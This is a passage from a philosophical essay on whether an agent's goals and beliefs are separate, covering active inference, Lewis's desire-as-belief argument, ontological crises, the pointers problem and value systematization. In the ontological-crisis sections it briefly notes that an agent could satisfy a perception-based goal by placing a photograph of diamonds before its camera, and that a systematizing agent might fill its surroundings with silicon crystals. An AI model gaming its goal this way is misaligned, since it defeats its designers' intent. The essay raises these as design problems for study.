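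The commenter's own account of learning algorithms gives some support to the joint view. A learner that has seen A, B and C in sequence has to decide how many repetitions it needs before it expects C to follow A and B. The commenter says that no number is right everywhere, and that the best one depends partly on how serious different mistakes would be. How serious a mistake is depends on what the agent values. An animal that risks being eaten should learn the signs of a predator from one bad experience, but can take longer to learn which bush has slightly sweeter berries. A designer could still store these numbers separately from the goal, though she might have to adjust them whenever she changed the goal.

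### How an agent divides up the possibilities

An independent argument for the joint view comes from the philosophy of decision-making. Before an agent can compare options, it must divide the possibilities into options and outcomes. A person planning tomorrow can ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out. Each question divides the same day differently and may lead to a different choice. According to this argument, the way a person divides the possibilities already reflects some of what she values.

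Masha, for example, grew up in an observant Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer sees any point in keeping meat and dairy apart. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something else. Her former values still influence what she does through how she frames her decisions.

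The obvious reply is that the division is a tool for serving her values. This would be true of an artificial agent whose designer fixed its goal and then chose the best division for it. Ho and colleagues (2022) define the value of such a simplified picture of the world as the expected utility of the best plan an agent can make with it, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. Suppose a designer can give machines that work in hedge mazes either a flat grid or a detailed three-dimensional scene. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this.

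| Goal | Flat grid | Detailed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Find the way out | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| Trim the hedges | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The machine that looks for the exit should use the grid. The hedge trimmer should use the scene, because the grid leaves out the height of the hedges. Someone who saw only the two pictures could guess which machine had which goal, but only because the designer worked out the pictures from the goals and the resources each picture requires.

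People don't appear to divide up the world according to what they currently want. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) showed French and German speakers films of people moving about and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of movement changed. French tends to use a new verb at such points, whereas German often uses one verb for the whole movement. Other divisions, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, seem common to everyone.

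A person has good reasons not to redraw all her divisions each time her values change. Redrawing them would take a great deal of effort, and she would have to translate everything she remembered into the new scheme. If she later changed her mind again, the effort would be wasted. Defenders of the argument conclude that her divisions are a second place where she stores values, alongside whatever currently rewards her. On their account, Masha is ambivalent, and she could become consistent either by dropping the question about meat and dairy or by coming to care about the answer again.

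The step from influence to valuing is the weakest in the argument. The film experiment shows that people don't divide events only according to their goals, but a French speaker who sees two events where a German speaker sees one doesn't seem to *care* about anything different. The experiment also doesn't test whether a person's former values survive in how she divides events, as Masha's are supposed to. That suggestion rests on more general evidence that memories are slow to update.

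Whether Masha still values the old rule also depends on what valuing is. On Jahn and Beck's dispositional account, always raising the question might count as a small part of valuing, since it is a disposition to deliberate in a certain way. On the inner-state account, it might be only a habit left over from her old values. If a friend pointed this out and she laughed and stopped asking, it would look like a habit, but if she was reluctant to put cheese on a burger, she would seem to have kept some of the value.

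The case for counting divisions as part of valuing is stronger when the divisions concern what a person claims to care about. Hamza says he cares about birds, and always picks the option that he thinks is best for them. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that a visible coating does much more to stop birds flying into the glass. One such lapse is a mistake, but if he *never* sorted his options in a way that mattered to birds, we would start to doubt that he cared about them much. Seidman (2008) similarly holds that caring about someone is partly a matter of attending to their interests, which requires drawing the right distinctions.

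This argument applies to any agent with limited computing power and changing values, human or not, because all such agents have the same reasons not to keep redrawing their divisions. But its defenders say that it doesn't apply to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, for example, an option is equally desirable however finely the agent divides it, so the choice of division can't affect what the agent does. The argument also doesn't apply to the hedge-maze machines, as long as their designer is willing to work out a new picture of the maze whenever she gives them a new goal.

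## The view that one kind of state does both jobs

On the fourth view of the division, the same states do the jobs of both values and beliefs, so there is no answer to which of Masha's states are values and which are beliefs. We could still ask that question if her old values only affected how she plans lunch.

A weight on a spring is perhaps the simplest system in which one state does both jobs. If someone pulls the weight two centimetres from its resting place, the spring pulls it back, and at four centimetres it pulls twice as hard. Anyone who measured the force could work out how far the weight was out of place, so the force carries information, as a belief would. The same force also moves the weight back, as a desire would.

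Suppose someone moves the hook that holds the spring, so that the weight comes to rest one centimetre further right. We could describe the spring as having a new goal, or as having its old goal but being wrong about the weight's position by a centimetre. With a thermostat, we could settle the same question by checking whether the thermometer was still accurate, but the spring has no separate part that measures the weight's position.

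A spring is hardly an agent, though, and one force is enough for it because it does only one thing. A dog that hears its owner's car may run to the door or jump off a sofa it isn't allowed on. The sound is the same in both cases, so something else must determine what the dog does. Anyone who thinks agents need only one kind of state has to explain this flexibility.

### Goals as predictions

According to the theory of *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch between the two. It can do this by changing the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (Yon et al., 2020) describes how the theory would explain a hungry rat's behaviour. The rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later. On this account, the rat's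 desire not to be hungry is its expectation that it won't be.

Critics asked why such an agent wouldn't stay in a dark room, where it could predict everything correctly. Defenders answered that animals persistently expect to be fed and to find out new things, and a dark room wouldn't meet those expectations.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe a problem with this answer that another philosopher, Klein, had raised. A thirsty agent's expectation that she will drink must resist evidence, or she could remove the mismatch by no longer expecting to drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to stop expecting to drink it. She could expect to drink *unless the water is contaminated*, but she would need a similar exception for almost everything that might go wrong. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she only has to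 want the water less.

In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced models that compare whole plans by their *expected free energy*. This approach to action goes by the name of active inference. In the form that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) uses, the expected free energy of a plan π is approximately

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) × ln P(o) − I(π)

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. Q(o | π) is the probability that the agent will observe o if it follows the plan. P(o) is also a probability, but it expresses how much the agent prefers o. I(π) is the *information gain*, which measures how far the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

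Suppose a camper on a cold night has preferred probabilities of 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. Their natural logarithms, −0.105 and −2.303, act as her utilities. She can stay in her tent, light a fire, or walk to a hut, where she would also learn which of two equally likely paths leads home, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. The last column of the table gives −G, so the highest number is best.

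| Plan | Chance of being warm | Preference term | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the tent | 0.3 | −1.64 | 0 | −1.64 |
| Light a fire | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Walk to the hut | 0.6 | −0.98 | 0.69 | −0.29 |

The camper walks to the hut, although the fire is more likely to keep her warm. In ordinary decision theory, knowing the path would be valuable only if it could help her get something else she wanted, but here information counts for its own sake. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) explains that without the information term, the agent maximises expected utility. The camper would then light the fire. She would also light it if her preference for warmth were stronger. With preferred probabilities of 0.99 for warmth and 0.01 for cold, the fire scores −0.93 and the hut −1.15.

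Any finite list of utilities can also be converted into preferred probabilities by raising e to the power of each utility and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities rank the outcomes in the same order as the utilities.

However, these preferred probabilities may not be beliefs. The camper thinks she has a 0.3 chance of being warm if she stays in her tent, and her preferred probability of 0.9 doesn't contradict this because it isn't a forecast. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) remarks that it seems odd to equate what an agent prefers with what it thinks probable, since a person born into poverty may think it highly probable that she will lack basic goods. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that the distributions for preferences and beliefs usually differ, even though researchers write both with the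 letter P, which suggests that the preferences belong to the agent's model of the world.

*pymdp* (2022), which presents a programming library for active inference, describes the preferences as a "goal vector", a list of numbers that the program combines with its predictions. The preferences and predictions are both numerical, but they do different jobs. If a programmer swapped the camper's 0.9 and 0.1, the camper would seek out the cold with the same knowledge of fires and huts. Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent can believe it is in one state while desiring another, just as Hume's followers think people do.

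The philosopher Andy Clark had already defended the single-state view against related objections. In *Beyond Desire* (2020), he argues that desires emerge from webs of prior beliefs, which shape the brain's predictions and enable some of them to cause action. As Junker and colleagues explain his account, the camper predicts what she would observe if she acted, and treats this prediction as already true. It conflicts with the cold she feels, and she removes the conflict by lighting a fire. How strongly a prediction moves her depends on how much weight her brain gives it relative to sensory evidence.

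Clark's reply does explain everything in terms of predictions. But the camper must revise some predictions when her senses contradict them, and keep others until she has changed the world to match. The detective's list and the shopper's list differ in the same way, and this difference may matter more than whether both lists are made of predictions. Clark could still be right that the brain has no separate store of desires, if the same prediction can play either role as its weight changes. The models that use expected free energy don't support him on this, because they store preferences separately.

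### Goals in an agent's model of itself

A short 2026 proposal, written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, places an agent's goals among its actual forecasts. It concerns *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they model, so each has a *self-model* that represents the agent and its future actions. According to the proposal, an agent's goals are the events in its self-model that are probable only because the agent will act to make them happen.

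For example, a woman may be 95% sure she will be on the nine o'clock train, and know that she will miss it if she stays in bed. Being on the train is therefore one of her goals. She is even surer that the sun will rise, but that isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on her.

The definition also counts as goals some things that clearly aren't. The woman expects to wear down her shoes by walking to the station, and this too will happen only if she acts. And the definition leaves out goals she will probably fail to achieve. If she applies for a job she has a 5% chance of getting, she wants the job but doesn't expect to get it.

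A defender could exclude the shoes by asking what she would do if circumstances changed. If her bus didn't come, she would take a taxi to the station, but if the pavement were soft, she wouldn't look for a rougher one. This is a good test of her aims, but it relies on how she would change her plans, not just on how probable she thinks each event is. To include the job, the defender would have to drop the requirement that goals be probable, and that requirement made them resemble beliefs.

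Her reasons for expecting something also differ from her reasons for deciding on it. She expects to catch the train because she is usually punctual and the station is close, but she has decided to catch it because her sister is getting married. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that this is an "irreducible difference in the reasons". A defender could reply that the decision is an expectation that helps make itself true. But the wedding would still explain why she has this expectation rather than the equally self-fulfilling one that she will stay in bed, and the wedding is not evidence that she is punctual.

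Ngo's own essay, *On Goal-Models* (2026), is more cautious about merging the two. It suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't really know what a world model is. Still, if goals and beliefs have the same form, it makes sense to ask how far apart they are and whether the agent is moving from one towards the other.

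Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which have to score every possible outcome and therefore tend to rely on simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect's goal-model may be a detailed idea of how every part of a cathedral should fit together, and the architect can work towards it without being able to say which of two mediocre cathedrals is worse. Ngo thinks goal-models work best when the agent is already close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is so far from that goal that she first has to choose between plans, which requires some way of comparing them.

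He suggests that people make these choices by protecting an identity, such as "I'm a good person", choosing goals that fit it and avoiding evidence against it. When a reader asked why people prefer one identity to another, the answer was that they prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this preference ultimately comes from what the brain rewarded. If so, the explanation ends with reward, which isn't a model of anything.

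Another reader described a working system, the *decision transformer*, that seems to need only predictions. Engineers train a program to predict what happens in recordings of video games, then have it make the moves it predicts for a player who eventually wins. It has no utility function, yet it plays fairly well. But it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win, because it can copy things winners do that don't help them win, as a runner would by waving to the crowd because past winners did.

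The decision transformer shows that a prediction can serve as a plan. But an engineer could make the same program assume that the player loses without changing its knowledge of the game. The goal is the assumption the engineer supplies, so this agent too is separable in mechanism. Ngo's proposal likewise leaves an agent with two models, one of how things are and one of how it wants them to be.

### Desire as belief

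The belief that something is good is a more familiar candidate for a state that does both jobs. If a man believes it would be good to help an old woman across the road, perhaps he needs no further desire to motivate him. The American philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued against a precise version of this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996).

Lewis used Jeffrey's probabilities P and desirabilities V. For any proposition A, let Å be the proposition that A is good. The thesis Lewis attacked is that a rational agent always desires A exactly as much as she believes Å:

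V(A) = P(Å)

Here desirability runs from 0 to 1, so that it can match a probability. Lewis also assumed that learning A is true doesn't change how much the agent desires A, a condition that later writers call *Invariance*. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show how the two assumptions lead to trouble. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, and her desire for A stays the same, then her belief in Å must stay the same too. In other words, A can't be evidence for or against its own goodness:

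P(Å | A) = P(Å)

Suppose a woman's firm may send her to work in Lisbon. She thinks the chance that it will is 0.5, the chance that going would be good is 0.6, and the two are independent. She may stop treating them as independent when she learns something else.

| | Going would be good | Going would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The firm will send her | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The firm won't send her | 0.3 | 0.2 |

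A colleague who knows the firm's decision, and knows Lisbon, tells her only that if she isn't going, she is missing something good. This rules out the bottom right-hand box. The other three add up to 0.8, so the probability that going would be good rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But the probability that going would be good, given that the firm will send her, is still 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. According to the thesis, her desire to go now has degree 0.75 and will fall to 0.6 if she learns that she is going. This violates Invariance.

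Lewis concluded that the thesis is false except in trivial cases. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the thesis so that desires only *roughly* match beliefs about goodness doesn't help, because evidence can make the two differ widely. Other philosophers proposed versions of the thesis based on rival decision theories, and Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, examined how well Lewis's argument holds up under several of those theories.

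The thesis has another fault that doesn't depend on Invariance. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, but we want to save both about twice as much as we want to save either one. If our desire to save Ann has a strength of 0.95, the thesis implies that our degree of belief that saving both is good is about 1.9, but no probability can be greater than 1. The problem is that the thesis makes the strength of a desire depend only on how sure we are that something is good, when it should also depend on how good it is.

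Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that does this: a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If going to Lisbon has an equal chance of being worth 10 and worth 2, she should desire it to degree 6. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it. That makes it a better account of rational desire, but it also means the thesis can't be used to settle which side is right. An opponent of Hume can say that beliefs about goodness produce the desire, while a follower can say that a thing's goodness for a person depends on what she already wants.

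Hájek and Pettit point to a different gap in the proof, Lewis's assumption that Å is the same proposition before and after the evidence arrives. If the meaning of "good", like that of "here", depends on the state of the person using it, the proposition can change as her beliefs change. Evidence then need not make her desire and her belief differ in strength. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any desire, we can find *some* proposition that the agent believes to the same degree, but we have no reason to think that this proposition is about goodness.

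Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories make goodness or rightness depend on the agent in this way. On one of them, "going to Lisbon is good" means "I approve of going to Lisbon". This escapes Lewis's proof but doesn't replace desire with belief, because the woman must already approve of going for her belief to be true. Another theory they cite avoids this problem by defining the right act for someone as the one that produces the most expected goodness, calculated with her own probabilities but a measure of goodness that doesn't depend on her. When a doctor learns that a drug is risky, her probabilities change and so does what counts as right for her, which can be explained without mentioning what she wants.

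Bradley and List keep Å fixed and restrict the evidence. They divide propositions into those about facts, such as whether the firm will send her, and those about value, such as whether going would be good. If the agent treats the two sets as independent, learning a fact never changes her beliefs about value, and the thesis and Invariance can both hold. The colleague's message broke this independence because it was about both facts and value.

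Bradley and List don't claim that we can always keep facts and values apart like this. If the firm only sends people to places that suit them, its decision *is* evidence that Lisbon would be good for her. But they argue that her desire to go should then change when she learns of the decision, so Invariance is the assumption to give up.

This is a convincing answer to Lewis, but the first half of it creates a problem for the single-state view. If beliefs about value must be independent of all beliefs about facts, then the agent has one group of beliefs that determines what she wants and another that changes with ordinary evidence. The old division remains, but it is now between two kinds of belief. Giving up Invariance avoids this problem, since facts can then affect her beliefs about value in the same way as they affect her other beliefs.

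Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that Invariance conflicts with the usual scale in Jeffrey's theory, on which good news is worth less the more the agent expects it. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of surviving an operation. If learning nothing new is worth 0, then news of survival might be worth 1 and news of death −9. If her chance rises to 0.99, the values become 0.1 and −9.9, and once she is certain to survive, news of survival is worth 0.

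In this example, however, survival is always worth 10 more than death. If we gave survival a fixed value of 10 and death a fixed value of 0, learning that she will survive wouldn't change either number, and Invariance would hold. Bradley and Stefánsson say that desirability varies here because of how we represent it, and the underlying ranking of possible worlds need not change. So this argument shows that Lewis's position is inconsistent with the usual scale, but the Lisbon example is a better reason to doubt that learning a fact should never affect how much one wants it.

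Even if every rational agent's desires matched her beliefs about goodness, the desires and beliefs might still be separate states. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Michael Smith, who defends Hume's theory of motivation, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. Lewis, by contrast, saw no real difference between a desire that is necessarily connected to a belief and a belief that functions as a desire.

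The difference matters for someone like Barak, the depressed man who no longer attends to his partner's needs. Suppose he still believes it would be good to comfort Abby but has no desire to. A defender of the thesis can say that his depression has made him less than fully rational, so he isn't a counterexample. But if he can lose the desire and keep the belief, the two are not the same state.

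## Whether new concepts force a change of values

When an agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer apply to anything it believes exists, just as the villager could no longer try to please the river spirit once she stopped believing in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital (a former website about mathematics and AI safety), gives a simple example. An agent wants as much diamond as possible. It knows the physics of about 1900 and thinks of atoms as having no parts. Its utility is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then it learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. Its new model doesn't contain the partless atoms that its utility function was defined over.

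Atoms with six protons behave as the agent thought carbon did. Most have six neutrons, about one in a hundred has seven, and a very few have eight. Those with eight are carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. So the agent has to work out what carbon is in the new model, and whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

According to Arbital, if an agent could only consider worlds made of partless atoms, its simplest explanation for evidence of nuclei would be that a giant computer, itself made of partless atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent saw. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. It would do the same if it believed in nuclei but cared only about worlds without them, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether its beliefs or its values were at fault.

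A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, as Hutter did with AIXI's rewards. The possible sequences of perceptions stay the same whatever the agent believes about atoms. But de Blanc objects that we usually want an agent to change the world, and its perceptions are only a stand-in for the state of the world. For example, an agent whose goal was to see diamonds could satisfy it by putting a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera.

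### Matching old states to new ones

De Blanc's method keeps the old utility function U and adds a map, φ, from each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The agent scores a new state x by translating it and looking up the old score, U(φ(x)). If no single old state fits, φ can map x to several, with a probability for each.

To find φ, the method compares how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each. The method proceeds as follows:

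1. Choose a trial φ, and a second map that goes from old states to new ones.
2. Translate a new state into the old ontology, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back.
3. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the predicted observations too.
4. Add up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

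The method does not use the names of the states. De Blanc tested it on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and then learns that there are five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found in ten runs. It also shows the scores for a different goal, standing at the third of the four old locations.

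| New location | Old location | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to location 4, which is one step from the right end, as old location 3 was. But old location 3 was also two steps from the left end, as new location 3 is. If the agent had cared about its distance from the left end, it would now be in the wrong place.

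Colthurst (2013) makes the general objection that U(φ(x)) gives every new state a score, but probably not the score the agent really wants. He also thinks agents will seldom need to construct φ from scratch, because evidence for a new theory usually shows how the old concepts relate to it. For example, physicists learned from special relativity both which velocities were possible and how to combine them. Similarly, an agent might learn about nuclei by experimenting on samples it already called carbon. If it found a trace of carbon-14 in them, it could conclude that carbon-14 had been carbon all along, or that the samples had been slightly impure.

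De Blanc's method would probably match carbon-14 to the old carbon, since it forms the same bonds. If the old model also predicted that diamonds last forever, the match would be worse, because carbon-14 decays. In both cases, the match would depend on how carbon-14 behaves and not on why the agent wanted diamond.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It doesn't cover agents that gain new senses or new ways of acting, and it can produce different maps in different runs. He also raises the problem of an agent that has a single model, with utilities for only some of the model's states, and must extend them to the rest. The diamond agent has this problem even after it has identified ordinary carbon.

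### Goals that wait for a model

A designer could instead leave part of the utility function blank until the agent has learned its model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes giving the agent a description of what to look for in the learned model. The agent finds the part that fits the description and scores outcomes by the state of that part.

One of Hibbard's examples works like a row of three lamps, with the middle one hidden from the agent. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly signals whether the hidden lamp is on, but its designer has described this lamp only as the one the agent can't observe. At each step, the middle lamp copies the first lamp's previous state, and the last lamp copies the middle lamp's previous state. The first lamp follows a rule that depends on the other two, but breaks it 1% of the time. The two visible lamps usually repeat a seven-step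 pattern, which they couldn't produce alone because two lamps have only four combinations of on and off. The agent infers that there is a third lamp, and its goal then refers to that lamp.

The agent can also replace its view of the lamps with any picture it likes, but Hibbard shows that it won't. If it did, the first lamp's occasional lapses would soon make it lose track of the hidden one. The agent's utility depends on the hidden lamp itself, so it has a reason to keep looking.

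The diamond agent's description of diamond might be "the hard, clear material in these stones, made of units each bonded to four others of the same kind". The agent can search its old model for whatever fits this description and find carbon atoms with no parts, then search its new model and find nuclei with six protons. Hibbard expects the things a description matches to change as the model improves. He also warns that a description may fit nothing in the model, or several things, so the designer has to make some correct assumptions about the world in advance.

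For ordinary carbon, this works well. For carbon-14, the answer depends on whether "of the same kind" means having the same number of protons or the same weight. The designer didn't know about neutrons, so they had no reason to specify which.

### The pointers problem

People seem to have goals of this kind, since they care about things they infer but don't directly observe. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* calls these *latent variables*, the hidden quantities that a model uses to explain what the agent observes. A woman may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy. Merely believing that he is happy wouldn't be enough for her. But "happy" and "friend" are concepts in her model of the world, and her model may be wrong. If she wants the ghosts in her house to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would fulfill her wish.

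Wentworth's problem is to find out what, if anything, the latent variables in someone's model correspond to in the world, and what "correspond" means. Suppose someone with a better model wants to help the woman. If he plans with her model, he will make bad predictions, but his own may not contain the things she values. An agent that has just replaced its ontology faces the same problem when it interprets its own goals.

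The problem is worst when the concept has no counterpart in the new model, as with ghosts or the villager's river spirit. Diamond is easier because it is a real pattern in the world, and a better model will still need some way to represent it. In *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant point out that human values concern things like people and tables, so they usually survive even a radical change in physical theory. A jeweller who has never thought about atoms can learn about neutrons without having to rethink what she values. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the higher-level concepts change.

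A commenter on Arbital's article argued that the crisis comes from the artificial way the designer specified the goal. An agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could keep learning the same way after its theory of physics changed, and would revise its idea of the referent along with its other beliefs. This is a good reason to expect many changes of ontology to cause little trouble. The argument is less helpful for carbon-14, because experience with ordinary diamonds may not show whether "diamond" covers a crystal unlike any of them.

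### When a concept is sure to survive

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when an agent can be certain that the information in one of its concepts is also in another agent's model. Suppose Alice and Bob study two chips from the same stone and agree on the probability of every possible pair of observations. Each has a latent variable that fully explains any connection between the chips, meaning that once Alice or Bob knows its value, learning about one chip tells them nothing more about the other. Alice's variable is which mineral the stone is made of.

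If Alice can also tell which mineral it is from either chip alone, then Bob's variable must determine hers, whatever concepts he uses. His variable has to carry all the information that the chips share, which includes the type of mineral. Alice can be sure of a translation only if each chip alone determines the value of her variable, because Bob could use a complete description of either chip as his. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*, and show that a translation still approximately exists if the conditions approximately hold.

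One of their examples is the temperature of a gas, which can be determined from any sizeable part of the gas. As evidence that people share many such concepts, they note that babies can learn a word from a few examples, which would be very hard if the babies hadn't already picked out its likely meanings. According to *elementary condensation*, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat also implies that agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it.

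We can treat Alice as the diamond agent before it learned about nuclei, and Bob as the same agent afterwards. The theorem then explains why the agent should be able to recognise familiar diamonds in its new model. But it applies only to observations to which both models assign the same probability. A crystal of pure carbon-14 would have the bonds of diamond but weigh more than ordinary diamond. If that combination was impossible in the old model but is possible in the new one, the theorem doesn't determine whether the old concept includes it.

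### Acting only on what is clear

Benson-Tilsen argues that a learning mind must accept either changed values or conflict. Part of his case is an argument from language, which starts from unclear cases like this. An agent's values push it towards some of the worlds it can conceive of and away from others. Which worlds it can conceive of depends on its language, by which he means all its concepts. When the agent absorbs new understanding, its language changes, and so does the set of worlds its values have to rank. There may be several ways to translate the old values into the new language, with nothing in those values to favour one.

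Before the diamond agent knew about neutrons, it couldn't distinguish a world full of carbon-12 diamonds from one full of carbon-14 diamonds. Now it can, and its utility function has to rank them. Even scoring them equally is a new judgement, because the agent had never considered the difference.

If the agent followed Benson-Tilsen's suggestion of acting on new understanding only when the results are clear in its old concepts, it wouldn't have to rank the two worlds. It would use nuclear physics to build a better furnace for making ordinary diamonds, but it would leave carbon-14 alone.

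This caution can leave the agent with less of what it values. Suppose it can make either 5 kilograms of ordinary diamond, or 4 kilograms of ordinary diamond and 10 of carbon-14 diamond. It makes the 5 kilograms, because it knows that ordinary diamond counts. This gains it a kilogram if carbon-14 diamond doesn't count, but if it does, the agent has passed up 14 kilograms for 5. Giving carbon-14 diamond a 0.5 probability of counting would make the second plan worth an expected 9 kilograms, but that calculation assumes there is a fact about whether it counts. Arbital suggests that an artificial agent should ask its programmers instead of averaging over the possible meanings, though not every agent has someone to ask.

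The agent can't apply the rule too strictly, either. Almost every diamond contains some carbon-13, which the old language had no word for. If every detail of a plan needed a clear meaning in the old terms, the agent could never make a diamond. So it has to decide which new details it can ignore.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes deciding what a concept includes by staying close to past examples. Suppose someone learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 aren't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes numbers in the billions. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower and still fairly simple. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is even narrower, but it allows nothing new. A similarly narrow concept of diamond would allow the usual trace of carbon-13 and exclude a crystal of carbon-14. Someone still has to decide how narrow to make the concept, and *Conservative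 concept boundary* warns that an agent searching hard for ways to satisfy even a narrow concept might find a dangerous way to do so.

### Old values as special cases

New understanding can also change values that the agent can easily translate. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to see most of them as reasons for increasing welfare.

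A scientist wants a theory that is simple and fits the data, whereas someone systematising values wants a value that is simple and preserves the ones she already has. Ngo calls the aim of preserving existing values *conservatism*. Utilitarians have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant, so he thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. People also systematise some values far more than others. For example, they rarely feel any need for a theory of which foods they like.

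Silicon atoms can form the same kind of lattice as carbon atoms in diamond. If the diamond agent learned this, it might come to value any atom bonded to four others of its own kind, a simpler goal because it doesn't specify an element. The agent might then fill its surroundings with silicon crystals, even though it knew exactly what diamond was and how to make it. An agent that cared more about conservatism than simplicity would have no reason to change its goal.

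How simple a value is also depends on what the agent understands. Ngo expects agents to favour values that are easy to state in the concepts they already use to predict the world, so new concepts can make new values attractive. Values can also become narrower. For example, someone who starts out wanting to do good in general may end up caring mainly about one cause. Ngo's account is a hypothesis about how minds develop, supported by examples, and he leaves open how to measure simplicity or conservatism.

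### Discovery or choice

Translating a value into new concepts seems to involve both discovery and choice. If the diamond agent decided that carbon was the element with seven protons, it would be making a mistake that it could discover by testing a diamond. But two agents could agree on every fact about carbon-14 and still disagree about whether it counts. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees. Once people understand that a mind has parts, they can learn which parts of the human mind chimpanzees have and which they lack, but this doesn't settle how much chimpanzees matter.

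Even the easy case leaves some choice. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the motion of particles. They could value that motion as they valued warmth, or they could decide that real warmth doesn't exist and stop caring. Both responses are consistent. Arbital recommends the first as a default, on the grounds that learning what something is made of shouldn't by itself change how much we value it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover cases where a concept turns out to include two different things, such as the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli.

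If translation only required discovery, an agent's values could stay the same however much it learned. Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's Fahrenheit thermometer with a Celsius one. She has to change the setting from 68 to 20, but the thermostat will keep the room as warm as before. If she instead installs two thermometers, one near the floor and one near the ceiling, the old setting doesn't determine which of them should read 20. She has to add something to the goal, as the diamond agent must for carbon-14.

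New concepts can force an agent to extend its values, but its values and understanding can still be separate parts afterwards, just as the thermostat's setting is still separate from its thermometers. Whether they stay separate over time depends more on how the agent chooses to extend its values. If it wanted diamonds because they last, it can reject carbon-14 because it decays, and its goal already included more than its utility function recorded. But if it accepts carbon-14 only because that makes its model simpler, the process that improves its understanding is also changing its values.

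## Whether understanding can be gained without goals

The diamond agent had trouble with carbon-14 because it had a goal to translate into its new concepts. A learner with no goals would have nothing to translate, so it might keep improving its understanding without any change of values. People who think goals and understanding are separate parts tend to believe such a learner is possible, while those who think the two work jointly tend to doubt it.

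Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a finished body of knowledge is free of goals, whether the process of finding it is, and whether using it is. The answers may differ. For example, a printed tide table has no goals, but somebody chose to measure the tides rather than the winds, and a sailor consults the table because she wants to leave the harbour without running aground.

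### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

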